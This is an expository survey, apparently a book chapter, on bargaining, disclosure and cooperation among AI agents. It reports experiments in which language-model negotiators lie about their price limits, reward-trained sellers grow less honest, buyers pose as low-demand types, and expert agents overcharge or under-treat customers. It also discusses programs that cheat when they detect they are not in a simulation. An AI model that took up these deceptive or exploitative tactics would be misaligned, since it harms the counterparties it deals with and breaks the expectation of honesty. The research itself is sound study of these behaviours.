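If compatibility is the only assumption, members might open each game with a secret handshake, a series of moves that requires a particular reply, and refuse to cooperate with any newcomer who gets it wrong. With ten actions and a seven-round handshake, there are 9⁶, or 531,441, possible challenges. By the lower bound of Loftin and colleagues, the partner can lose at least 0.16 per later round, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the newcomer has records of about half a million games. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes records of about 8.7 million games,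 and each extra round in the handshake multiplies these numbers by nine.

Socially intelligent members can also use a handshake, provided it is short enough that a failed one barely lowers their total payoff. A newcomer with no records of such a population's behaviour therefore cannot be sure of cooperating with it. But because the members are consistent, a newcomer only has to imitate one until the pair has found a good way to play. It can then commit to its part in that way of playing, and its partner will learn to respond well.

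In the matching game, if the pair matches on B in half of the opening rounds and on S in the other half, the newcomer then picks B or S at random and plays it for the rest of the game. Its partner does best by matching that choice, which gives the partner an expected payoff at least as high as in the opening rounds.

With two actions, the upper bound of Loftin and colleagues implies that about 6.4 million recorded games are enough to keep the imitation error over five rounds below 0.05. By the same formula, imitating a member for all 50 rounds of a game would take about 4 × 10³⁵ recorded games. The five-round shortcut works only if members normally reach a good outcome in that time, and 6.4 million games is still far more than any hospital could record. These are worst-case figures for a newcomer that assumes nothing about how one situation resembles another, so a trained network might need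 far fewer games.

The newcomer succeeds because a consistent partner adapts to whoever commits first. Alice can exploit Bob for the same reason once she knows his regret guarantee. Loftin and colleagues assume an assistant that uses this adaptation to help its partner, but a selfish newcomer acting as player 1 could skip the random choice and always commit to B.

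## Language-model agents bargaining with hidden price limits

A program that negotiates a price for its owner needs what economists call a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If the buyer's limit is 10 and the seller's is 6, any price in between benefits both, and they have a gain of 4 to divide. But neither usually knows the other's limit. As with the pie, each may gain by lying, but here a lie can also prevent a deal that would benefit both.

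### What ideal bargainers could achieve

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even perfectly rational bargainers must miss some worthwhile deals. Their theorem applies when the buyer's value and the seller's cost vary independently over ranges that overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No bargaining procedure then has all of these properties:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
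- Neither side gains by acting as if it had a different limit.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the pair pays a subsidy.

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value could imitate this buyer and gain the difference in value whenever a trade occurred, so it must earn at least that much more by being honest. Adding these increases from 0 to v gives a profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers also need an average of 1/6. But trade creates an average total gain of only 1/6, so somebody else would have to pay the other 1/6.

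A simple rule that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied in 1983 does as well as any procedure can without a subsidy. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. In the best equilibrium, the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. The bid reaches the ask only when

v − c ≥ 1/4.

A buyer with a value of 0.6 therefore bids about 0.48, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks about 0.52, and they lose a gain of 0.2. A gain of size x has a probability density of 1 − x, so the average gain they realise is

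∫ x(1 − x) dx, from x = 1/4 to x = 1, which is 9/64.

The bargainers realise 27/32, or 84 per cent, of the possible gain of 1/6. They close only 56 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but the ones they miss are those with the least to gain. The agreement rate can therefore be a poor measure of how much value a pair of agents has realised.

### Three experiments

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 bargain over second-hand and retail goods. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in a total of 15,000 negotiations. The two sides made alternating offers for up to ten rounds and could also send messages. In a third of the negotiations no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. This experiment is the only one of the three that meets the theorem's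 condition of overlapping ranges.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used a six-round version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's rule. Two copies of the same model traded everyday goods such as rice and soap, and in some conditions one or both knew the other's limit. A worthwhile deal always existed. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. A fixed price of $2.10 would be acceptable to every such pair and give neither side a reason to lie about its limit, so the theorem can't explain a missed deal here.

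In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations and compared the models' behavior with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides act optimally given their beliefs and revise those beliefs after each offer. The table gives their main results, from 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models faced a copy of itself.

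| | Bergemann and colleagues | Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Liang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when a worthwhile deal existed | 86–98%, by model and role | 97.5–100% | 98.9% |
| Share of the possible gain realised | not reported | 97.5–100% | 95.4%; 66.2% after discounting for delay |
| Buyer's share of the realised gain | 24–47%, by model | about half, unless only one side knew the other's limit | 38–91%, by model |
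| Rounds to finish | about 6 to 7 of 10 | 2.3 to 4.8 of 6 | 3.0 of 10 (equilibrium: 1.25) |
| Statements about private information | not scored | mostly misleading | high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in about 14% of turns |

### Missed deals and slow ones

These agreement rates are much higher than the 56 per cent of the textbook equilibrium, but the two aren't directly comparable because the price ranges differ. The high rates are also consistent with the theorem. The models reach agreement partly because many of them make concessions that a more calculating bargainer would refuse, and a tougher opponent can exploit these concessions.

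Conceding quickly doesn't guarantee more deals. In the study by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer but closed the smallest share of worthwhile deals, 86.4 per cent. It also stopped soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average. OpenAI's o3 was the slowest buyer to concede and closed 98 per cent of worthwhile deals.

Liang and Xu's models almost always agreed eventually, so they lost only 1.1 per cent of the possible gain to failed talks. They lost another 2.9 per cent to badly chosen terms in otherwise profitable contracts, and far more to delay once the two sides discounted later rounds. In equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer responds with a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round 2. As sellers, the models instead made first offers that averaged 60.5 units, about halfway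 between the two possible demands and wrong for both, then searched for better terms by trial and error. Unlike delay between the union and the firm, this delay did not build a reputation for toughness.

How much the delay matters depends on what a round represents. With a discount factor of 0.9, two extra rounds reduce a payoff by 19 per cent, but two language models can exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu therefore treat the discounted figure as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the prompts, comparable negotiations lengthened from 3.4 to 4.0 rounds, and the models realised about as much of the undiscounted gain as before.

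Training can get an agent a larger share of each deal but so few deals that it gains less overall. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. After this training, the larger model's agreement rate when selling to GPT-4.1 fell from 97 to 49 per cent, while its share of the gain in completed deals rose from 39 per cent to at most 68. Across all negotiations, it captured no more than about 34 per cent of the gain, compared with 38 before training.

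### Deals that break an agent's own limit

An agent can reach a deal that leaves its owner worse off than no deal, for example by selling below cost. Bergemann and colleagues told every agent to check a deal against its limit before accepting. Fewer than 1 per cent of negotiations ended with an agent breaking its own limit when a worthwhile deal existed. When no such deal existed, sellers sometimes gave in to pressure and sold at a loss. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5 per cent of these cases against o3, but in only 2.3 per cent on average across all opponents.

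The loss rate in Liang and Xu's experiment depended heavily on the model. The three oldest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the three middle-ranking models in 0.6 per cent and the three strongest in none. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason step by step before answering, accounted for nearly all the losses. Buyers made most of the errors. They had to estimate expected sales under uncertain demand, while sellers only had to multiply unit cost by quantity.

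Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found a similar divide in negotiations among five parties. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games, but 68 per cent of those agreements broke at least one party's limit. With reasoning on, it reached agreement slightly less often, but only 15 per cent of its agreements broke a limit.

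A badly designed reward can train an agent to accept deals at a loss. After the imitation stage, Bergemann and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it gets a higher score. The profit part of the score was zero both when the agent walked away and when it accepted a loss, so agreeing to a deal never scored lower on that part than walking away. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model's rate of loss-making sales to o3-mini fell from 4 to 0.25 per cent after imitation, then rose to 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for breaking the price limit, which would distinguish accepting a loss from walking away.

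### Deals that one side dominates

Even when a deal respects both price limits and realises the whole gain, one side may get nearly all of it. In the tournament, o3 captured 77 per cent of the gain as a seller and 47 per cent as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 11.6 per cent when it bought from o3. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price quickly enough to reach a deal. A seller with a cost of 100 that followed o3's average pattern would first ask for 304, then give up 55 per cent of its margin and ask for about 192.

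Some of this advantage comes from the rules, because the seller posts the first price. Even when o3 faced a copy of itself, the seller got 68 per cent. The prompt also advised every model to open with aggressive offers, so the results show how well each model followed that advice rather than how it would bargain without any.

Liang and Xu found the clearest evidence that agents can bargain efficiently but divide the gain unequally. Two copies of Qwen3-Max realised 98.7 per cent of the possible gain, but the buyer took 91 per cent of what they realised. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were almost as efficient, and the buyer took 38 per cent. These tendencies persist when different models bargain with each other. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent when selling to the other companies' flagship models, so an owner who judged it by its efficiency against its own copies would miss how much it gives away as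 a seller.

Patience affected the split more than the choice of model did. Each side knew the other's discount factor. When the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13 per cent, but the buyer received 40 per cent. With a patient buyer and an impatient seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was 91 per cent, but the buyer received 71 per cent. The models moved the split in the direction theory predicts, but kept it much closer to even.

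In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew the other side's price limit did worse than their uninformed partners. Theory predicts the opposite, because an informed seller should be able to hold out for a price just below the buyer's limit. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew the buyer's limit got only 29 per cent of the possible gain, while the uninformed buyer got 70. When the buyer was the informed side, it got 32 per cent and the seller 68. All five models showed this reversal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent makes an ambitious opening offer without knowing how ambitious it is, and the informed agent moves towards it. The informed agent can see that it will still make a profit, which may make conceding seem acceptable.

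### Honesty and credulity

Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each transcript and both agents' true limits, and had it rate the agents' honesty and credulity. On the honesty scale, 0 is an outright lie, 1 a misleading claim, 2 silence about damaging facts and 4 full helpfulness even against the agent's own interest. Agents that knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty. Their uninformed partners scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 4 means trusting completely. When neither side knew the other's limit, most agents were more sceptical.

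In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept no less than $1.32, and the buyer could pay no more than $2.64. The seller claimed that $1.50 barely covered its flour and time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. They settled at $2.30, which gave the seller 74 per cent of the gain. Such lies didn't give informed agents an advantage on average, since these agents ended up with less than half of the gain.

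The five models differed in honesty but averaged about the same profit. This doesn't show that honesty has no effect on profit, because each model played only against itself. If two copies nearly always reach a deal, their average share of the gain must be close to half, however much they lie. The training experiments are more informative. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3-8B seller for its own profit while its partner remained an untrained copy. With one training method, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.72 when it knew the buyer's limit, and the average price rose slightly above that limit. The buyer, which had kept 63 per cent of the gain before the seller was trained, now made a small loss on average. The seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

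Training both sides together favoured the seller, and in one condition the two sides' combined gain fell from 90 to 83 per cent of the maximum possible. The wording of the messages hardly changed. In one negotiation over salt, a trained seller spoke of "a mutually agreeable deal" while asking $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17, and they settled at $6.50. A check that looked only for suspicious language would probably have missed this, because the seller applied pressure through its asking price.

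An agent can also hide its type through the contract it asks for. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a high-demand buyer can pose as a low-demand one, but this is more profitable than honesty only if the seller takes most of the gain. Under their payoff formula, the best order creates an expected gain of about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. If the sides split the gain evenly, an honest high-demand buyer gets 1,080. One posing as a low-demand buyer gets about 720, made up of 480 from the split and 240 because it is sure to sell the whole small order. If the buyer's share is only 13 per cent, it gets 281 by being honest and 364 by posing. Since a less patient buyer gets a smaller share, posing should be most common when the buyer is much less patient than the seller. The models posed least often when the buyer was very impatient, so they seem able to use the tactic but not to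 judge when it is profitable.

Conversation made only a modest difference. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent and the realised gain from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent. Models from different companies still differed in how they divided the gain.

### When the same agents meet again

In all three experiments, the agents exchange several offers but negotiate only once, so they have no repeated relationship. An agent can reject a bad offer or walk away, but once the deal closes, it can't punish its partner for lying about its price limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that their agents remember nothing from earlier negotiations. The experiments therefore don't test whether reputation or the threat of future punishment could make the agents more honest or their shares more equal.

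Sarker and colleagues study a setting closer to a repeated relationship. The same five parties negotiate 20 different projects, each with new private values and limits. A deal needs four votes, and one party secretly wants every negotiation to fail, so all four honest parties have to agree. Between games, each agent keeps only a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party, starting at 0.5, and has no transcripts of earlier games.

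Sarker and colleagues compare three ways of updating the scores. In two of them, the model rates each party after a game, and the new score is 70 per cent of the old score plus 30 per cent of the rating. A party that earns 0.2 every time falls from 0.5 to 0.41 after one game and to 0.25 after five. In the third method, the model reports good and bad conduct and a fixed formula computes the score. With g units of good evidence and b of bad, it is

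(g + 1)/(g + b + 2),

and older evidence gradually counts for less.

By the fifth game, honest agents running on the two models that Sarker and colleagues study most closely gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments. But seeing the scores alone didn't significantly raise agreement. Some honest agents rejected acceptable proposals from parties they trusted because they thought it was too early to settle. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use trust when proposing and voting, agreement among Grok-4.1-Fast agents reached 68.5 per cent in one setting, up from 45.5 per cent without any trust scores. The largest gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16 percentage points.

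Accurate scores helped only when the agents also had instructions for using them. When every score was fixed at 0.5 or drawn at random, the instructions did not raise agreement significantly. Grok agents whose scores were formed before they had the instructions gained almost as much once they received them, so better scores did not cause the gain. But the scores measured whether a party obstructed agreement, not whether it told the truth about its limit, and the limits changed in every game. An honest party with a demanding limit could look much like the saboteur.

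In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), four GPT-5.1 experts set prices for four GPT-5.1 customers, without bargaining. Each customer has a small or a big problem, and only the expert can tell which. An expert can sell a cheap treatment that won't solve a big problem, sell an expensive one that the customer doesn't need, or charge for more than it provides. The repeated version runs for 16 rounds, and in some conditions customers can recognise an expert who treated them before and punish dishonesty by going elsewhere.

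In a single round, most of these markets collapse because customers stay away. Over 16 rounds, prices fall and most customers take part, but experts with default or selfish instructions keep cheating. Letting customers recognise experts often reduces under-treatment and overcharging slightly, but it also tends to increase unnecessary treatment and has no consistent effect on total welfare. A customer can tell from its payoff whether its problem was solved, but can't always tell whether a successful treatment was necessary or fairly charged. Everyone also knows which round is the last, so in equilibrium selfish experts have no reason to protect their reputation. Even so, human subjects in comparable experiments benefited more consistently from being able to recognise experts.

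Erlei and Meub also find that customers respond to the level of prices and overlook the incentives those prices give experts. Suppose experts must charge for the treatment they actually give, which costs them 2 if it is cheap and 6 if it is thorough. Prices of 3 and 7 earn the expert a profit of 1 on either treatment, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong one, and a customer whose problem is worth 10 to solve gains 5 on average. Prices of 3 and 6 are lower, but only the cheap treatment is profitable. An expert seeking profit therefore gives it to everyone, and because it fails half the time, the customer gains only 2 on average. Fraud almost disappeared only when the experts' instructions told them to care about inequality or total welfare, so the improvement came from changing the experts' goals rather than from the customers' power to leave.

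## Agents that can prove their private information

The rendering agent in the server example could hide its preferences from its partner, but a software agent may store such preferences as data that another program can read. If the rendering agent had to show that data, it couldn't claim a preference it didn't have. Game theorists call disclosure verifiable when an agent can stay silent but can't prove anything false.

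### When silence gives the answer away

Sometimes private information comes out simply because agents are able to prove it. Suppose a seller's item is worth 2, 6 or 10 to buyers with equal probability. Only the seller knows which, and buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth. If every seller stays silent, the price is 6, so a seller whose item is worth 10 earns more by proving it. Buyers then expect a silent seller's item to be worth only 4, so a seller whose item is worth 6 proves it too, and buyers can infer that any seller who is still silent has an item worth 2. Economists call this unravelling, and Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each analysed it in 1981.

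Unravelling can fail if proof is costly, if buyers aren't sure that a silent seller has any proof to show, or if the proof also reveals something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the last problem with two countries on the verge of war.

Country 1 proposes a division of a territory worth 1, and country 2 accepts or fights. The following numbers fit the example. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. A sneak attack on the right place raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place lowers country 1's by 0.15, so country 1 won't attack without knowing which place is right.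 Inspectors who assess the army would also discover the weak point.

A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.2. Country 1 could offer 0.6 and be sure of peace, but it does better to offer 0.2 and risk war, which gives it 0.68 on average instead of 0.4. With p for country 2's chance of winning and c for the costs of war, the low offer is best whenever the probability of a strong army is below

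(p_strong − p_weak)/(p_strong − p_weak + c₁ + c₂),

which is 2/3 here. A strong country 2 therefore fights. If it let the inspectors in, country 1 would offer 0.6 and then attack the weak point, leaving it with 0.4. It prefers the war.

### Making disclosure conditional

DiGiovanni and Clifton add a step before this game. Each agent learns its own type, and then all agents simultaneously submit commitment devices. Each device has two parts, both of which depend on the other agents' devices. The response function determines the agent's action, and the disclosure function determines which other agents see the agent's type. A shared random signal lets the devices base their choices on the same coin toss.

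Two agents who each say "I'll disclose if you do" could wait for each other for ever. The theorem avoids this by having each device check which devices the others submitted, instead of what those devices go on to do:

1. The agents have a target in mind, a plan that gives an action to each agent for every combination of types. If all of them submit the agreed device, the devices reveal everyone's true type and carry out the plan.
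2. If one agent submits anything else, the other devices reveal nothing to it and hold it to its minimax value. With three or more agents, the others still reveal their types to one another so that they can coordinate the punishment.
3. The punishers don't know the type of the agent that departed. The target must therefore give every type at least what it could get against one and the same punishment.
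4. The punished agent doesn't know the punishers' types either, and could often do better if it did. This is why the devices keep them hidden.

No type then gains by submitting a different device. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents can reach exactly the feasible payoffs that meet the condition in step 3.

In the war example, country 1's device can punish by offering nothing and attacking one of the two places at random. This limits country 2's payoff to 0.5 if it is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. The random attack lowers country 1's own payoff by 0.025 on average, but its device has to carry it out anyway. Country 2's device can punish by refusing every offer, which limits country 1's payoff to 0.52.

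| Outcome | Country 2 strong: country 1, country 2 | Country 2 weak: country 1, country 2 | Country 1 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.2, 0.6 (war) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Disclosure without conditions | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9, 0 | 0.82 |
| Conditional disclosure, country 2 gets 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Conditional disclosure, country 2 gets 0.7 or 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 |

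In the last two rows, country 2 admits the inspectors only because country 1's device must make the agreed offer and not exploit the weak point. A weak country 2 has to disclose as well, since refusing now brings punishment instead of the old offer of 0.2. The agreement in the third row divides the territory according to each side's chance of winning. It avoids every war, but country 1's expected payoff is lower than it was without the devices. The theorem guarantees each agent only its minimax value, so an efficient equilibrium can leave an agent worse off than before.

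### Commitment without proof, and proof without commitment

Binding commitments alone wouldn't secure peace here. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) studies agents who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types, and finds that their payoffs must also be incentive compatible. A plan that always avoids war would then have to give a strong and a weak country 2 the same share, because a weak one would claim to be strong if strong ones got more. A strong country 2 can't be held below 0.5, so country 1 would get at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.52 it can guarantee itself by always fighting.

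If agents can prove their types, their agreements no longer need to be incentive compatible. In the pie example, a keen player 2 could not pass as mild, so the players could choose the division that is efficient and equitable for each type. A buyer and seller with private price limits could make every trade that would benefit them both, which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem otherwise rules out.

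Proof alone might be enough if country 2 could show its strength without showing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, argues that unravelling then restores peace. But with the numbers above, a strong country 2 gets 0.6 whether it proves its strength or fights, so it gains nothing by disclosing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games in which an agent gets no more than its reservation payoff once its private information is fully known. Such games can have many equilibria, and in some the agent does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

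Disclosure can also fail when there is nothing to exploit. The 2022 version takes an example from Kovenock, Morath and Münster in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value and each bids half the square of that value. Firms with values of 0.8 and 0.6 bid 0.32 and 0.18, so the first gains 0.48 and the second loses 0.18. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value could win with a token bid while the other bids nothing. Before learning its rival's value, a firm that values the prize at 0.8 would then expect to gain almost 0.64, instead of 0.32.

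### Programs that simulate each other

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with specific other devices, so a harmless change to one agent's code would trigger punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version for programs that respond to each other's behaviour. They build on a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies what it does. If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

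The new program has to check whether its counterpart would disclose its private information and whether that counterpart would play its part in the target. All the simulations at the same depth share a random number, so they stop together. The programs can't observe their depth, because a program that detected a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real encounter.

A cheat can still profit when the program cooperates outright. If u is the highest payoff in the game, the most it can gain is

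u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

or about 2 per cent of u when ε is 0.01. A smaller ε also means longer simulations. They end once two successive depths both draw a number below ε, which takes about 110 levels on average when ε is 0.1 and about 10,100 when it is 0.01. Each call can trigger two more, so a practical version would have to store answers and reuse them.

### Readable code and a common target

An agent must also convince its counterpart that the code it shows is the code that will run. But if it shows everything, the counterpart may read its private data without revealing its own. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the data in separate modules. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both agree to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes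 its contents.

Both ideas are harder to apply to neural networks, whose commitments may be spread across millions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. They wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system or human institution was transparent enough to meet the theorem's assumptions.

Even perfectly readable agents must target the same outcome to cooperate. In the war example, the theorem supports outcomes that give a strong country 2 any share from half the territory to all of it. If country 1's device is set to the outcome in the table's last row and country 2's is set to the one in the row above, each device punishes the other. The countries then go to war even though both can prove all their private information. Learning agents that follow different fairness rules fail in a similar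 way.

### What repetition can replace

DiGiovanni and Clifton's agents interact once and are bound by their commitment devices. In a repeated game, the fear of losing future cooperation can partly replace these devices, but it doesn't prove any player's type, so Pęski's incentive compatibility condition still applies, however patient the players are. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares the two settings for a class of games in which one punishment works against every type. Whatever players can achieve by repeating such a game forever, they can also achieve in a single round with binding agreements, but the reverse isn't always true. Forges and Salomon, in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputations*, show that their version of this result holds when players don't discount the future but fails when they do, even if they are very patient.

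Repeating the game also does little to protect a secret, because the other side can't unlearn it. Suppose the two countries divide the territory's income every year, and a strong country 2 has admitted the inspectors in return for 0.7 a year. Country 1 gets 0.3 a year if it keeps its promise, and 0.4 in a year when it attacks the weak point. Country 2's harshest response is to fight every year. But country 1 now knows where to attack, so it would still get 0.2 from the war and 0.1 from the weak point. That total of 0.3 is what it gets by keeping its promise, so the threat doesn't deter it, however patient it is. If country 2 settles for 0.65 a year, the same threat can work once country 1's discount factor is at least (0.45 − 0.35)/(0.45 − 0.3) = 2/3.

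### Hardware that forgets

Researchers have since looked for reliable ways to ensure that a program deletes what it was told. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who can't sell an idea without describing it, and an investor who can use the idea for free after hearing it. Each sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The inventor's agent discloses the idea there. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the session.

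Suppose the idea is worth 0.8 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. With no protection, the inventor keeps the idea secret and gets 0.4, and the investor gets nothing. Inside the sealed environment, the agents use the Nash bargaining rule, which sets a price of 0.6 and leaves the investor 0.2. A budget cap limits the loss if the investor's agent overpays by mistake.

The idea must not be so valuable that the hardware providers would rather steal it. Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude. If each has a chance p of being caught and a discovery costs a provider C, the secret is safe up to a value of

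k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

When p is one half, this equals C for a single provider and 21C for three. These results come from a model in which the hardware otherwise has no flaws.

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why proving selected facts with cryptography may not be enough. A buyer who sees proof only that something can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, because just knowing that a problem has a solution can be valuable to a rival.

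*Conditional Recall* (2025) extends the idea to other secrets. For example, an auctioneer that verifiably forgets the losing bids can't use them against the bidders later. Ordinary software can't guarantee this, because an agent could keep a hidden copy.

An agent can mislead with true evidence by choosing which parts to show. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only the results it likes. For example, an agent that passes a test half the time has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one pass if it can secretly take the test five times. The sender does worse than it would if it could commit to revealing every result, provided that it could gain from hiding results and the receiver is unsure enough how many extra experiments it can run.

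*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies agents that interact over time. In its framework, private reports and monitoring data become public only through a disclosure policy fixed in advance, and agents use what it reveals in later rounds. The framework requires only that the desired outcome be one possible equilibrium, so the agents could still settle on another.

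Experiments with language models suggest that readable code doesn't guarantee good conduct. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which language-model agents played games where they could inspect each other's programs. The agents showed both cooperative and deceptive behaviour.

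## Language-model agents in repeated games: reputation, punishment and contracts

Agents that can't read each other's code have to judge a partner by its past behaviour or rely on an outside party to enforce a deal. Several experiments test how well language models cooperate under these conditions. In most of them, every agent knows everyone's payoffs, and only the partner's strategy is private. Of the designs below, one also hides how much the partner values a shared resource, and another also hides whether the partner's prompt describes it as cooperative or selfish.

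### Reputation and punishment before language models

Reputation alone did little to make earlier learning agents cooperate. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten agents that met at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs and reputations were public. Agents earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners that had a good one and defecting against partners that had a bad one.

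Models in which agents copy whoever does well predict about 70 per cent cooperation under this rule when the partner gains five times what the cooperator gives up. At that ratio, the trained agents did hardly better than under a useless rule, and at ten times they reached only about 40 per cent. A good reputation brings no benefit while others ignore reputations, so always defecting remains an equilibrium, and the agents usually settled there. Cooperation became stable when some agents followed a fixed strategy that steered the rest and the learners received an extra reward for strategies that would do well against themselves.

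Punishment helped more in Dasgupta and Musolesi's (2023) *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, where learning agents could give up some of their own payoff to reduce another agent's. Punishing one's own partner promoted cooperation, especially when agents could also see reputations and choose their partners. Cooperation was highest when agents could also punish those who had cheated others, but total payoffs were higher when they could punish only their own partners.

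### Four games and four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested language models in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before they split it equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute, but each contributed point returns only 0.5 to its contributor.
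- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a whole-number price from 2 to 5. Equal prices earn each seller that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Both would like to stay at 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, until both reach 2.
- In the trust game, player 1 decides whether to invest more money with player 2, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives each 10. If player 2 keeps everything, it gets 20 and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 doesn't invest and player 2 doesn't share, each gets 4.

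Each game has an outcome that gives all players the same payoff and the highest possible total. The agents therefore only have to keep to an obvious fair deal, whereas in the matching game they had to choose between rival ideas of fairness.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six model configurations from 2024 and 2025, running nearly every possible match-up three times. The prompts gave all the payoffs and told each agent to maximise its own points. An agent had no information about which model its partner ran on or what strategy it would follow. The agents played the plain one-round game and also played under four mechanisms.

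With repetition, the same players meet again and see what happened in the last three rounds. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so the discount factor is 0.8. By the formula for the contractors' grim trigger, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.625 in the trust game.

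**Reputation.** Agents meet a new partner every round and see a record of that partner's recent moves. In a basic version, the record covers only the partner's own matches. A fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier opponents had done before they met, what those opponents' own opponents had done, and so on.

The fuller record can separate cheating from justified punishment. If an agent defected in the last round, it may have been punishing an opponent that had just cheated somebody, but it was probably cheating if the opponent had always cooperated. The basic record doesn't distinguish these cases, so an agent that punishes a cheater might be mistaken for one.

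**Mediators.** An agent can let a mediator move on its behalf. All players know in advance what the mediator will do for each possible number of delegating players. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it gives a payoff of 2 instead of 1 when the other player also delegates. A mediator that also cooperates for a lone delegator is a bad design, because the other player can get 3 by defecting instead of delegating.

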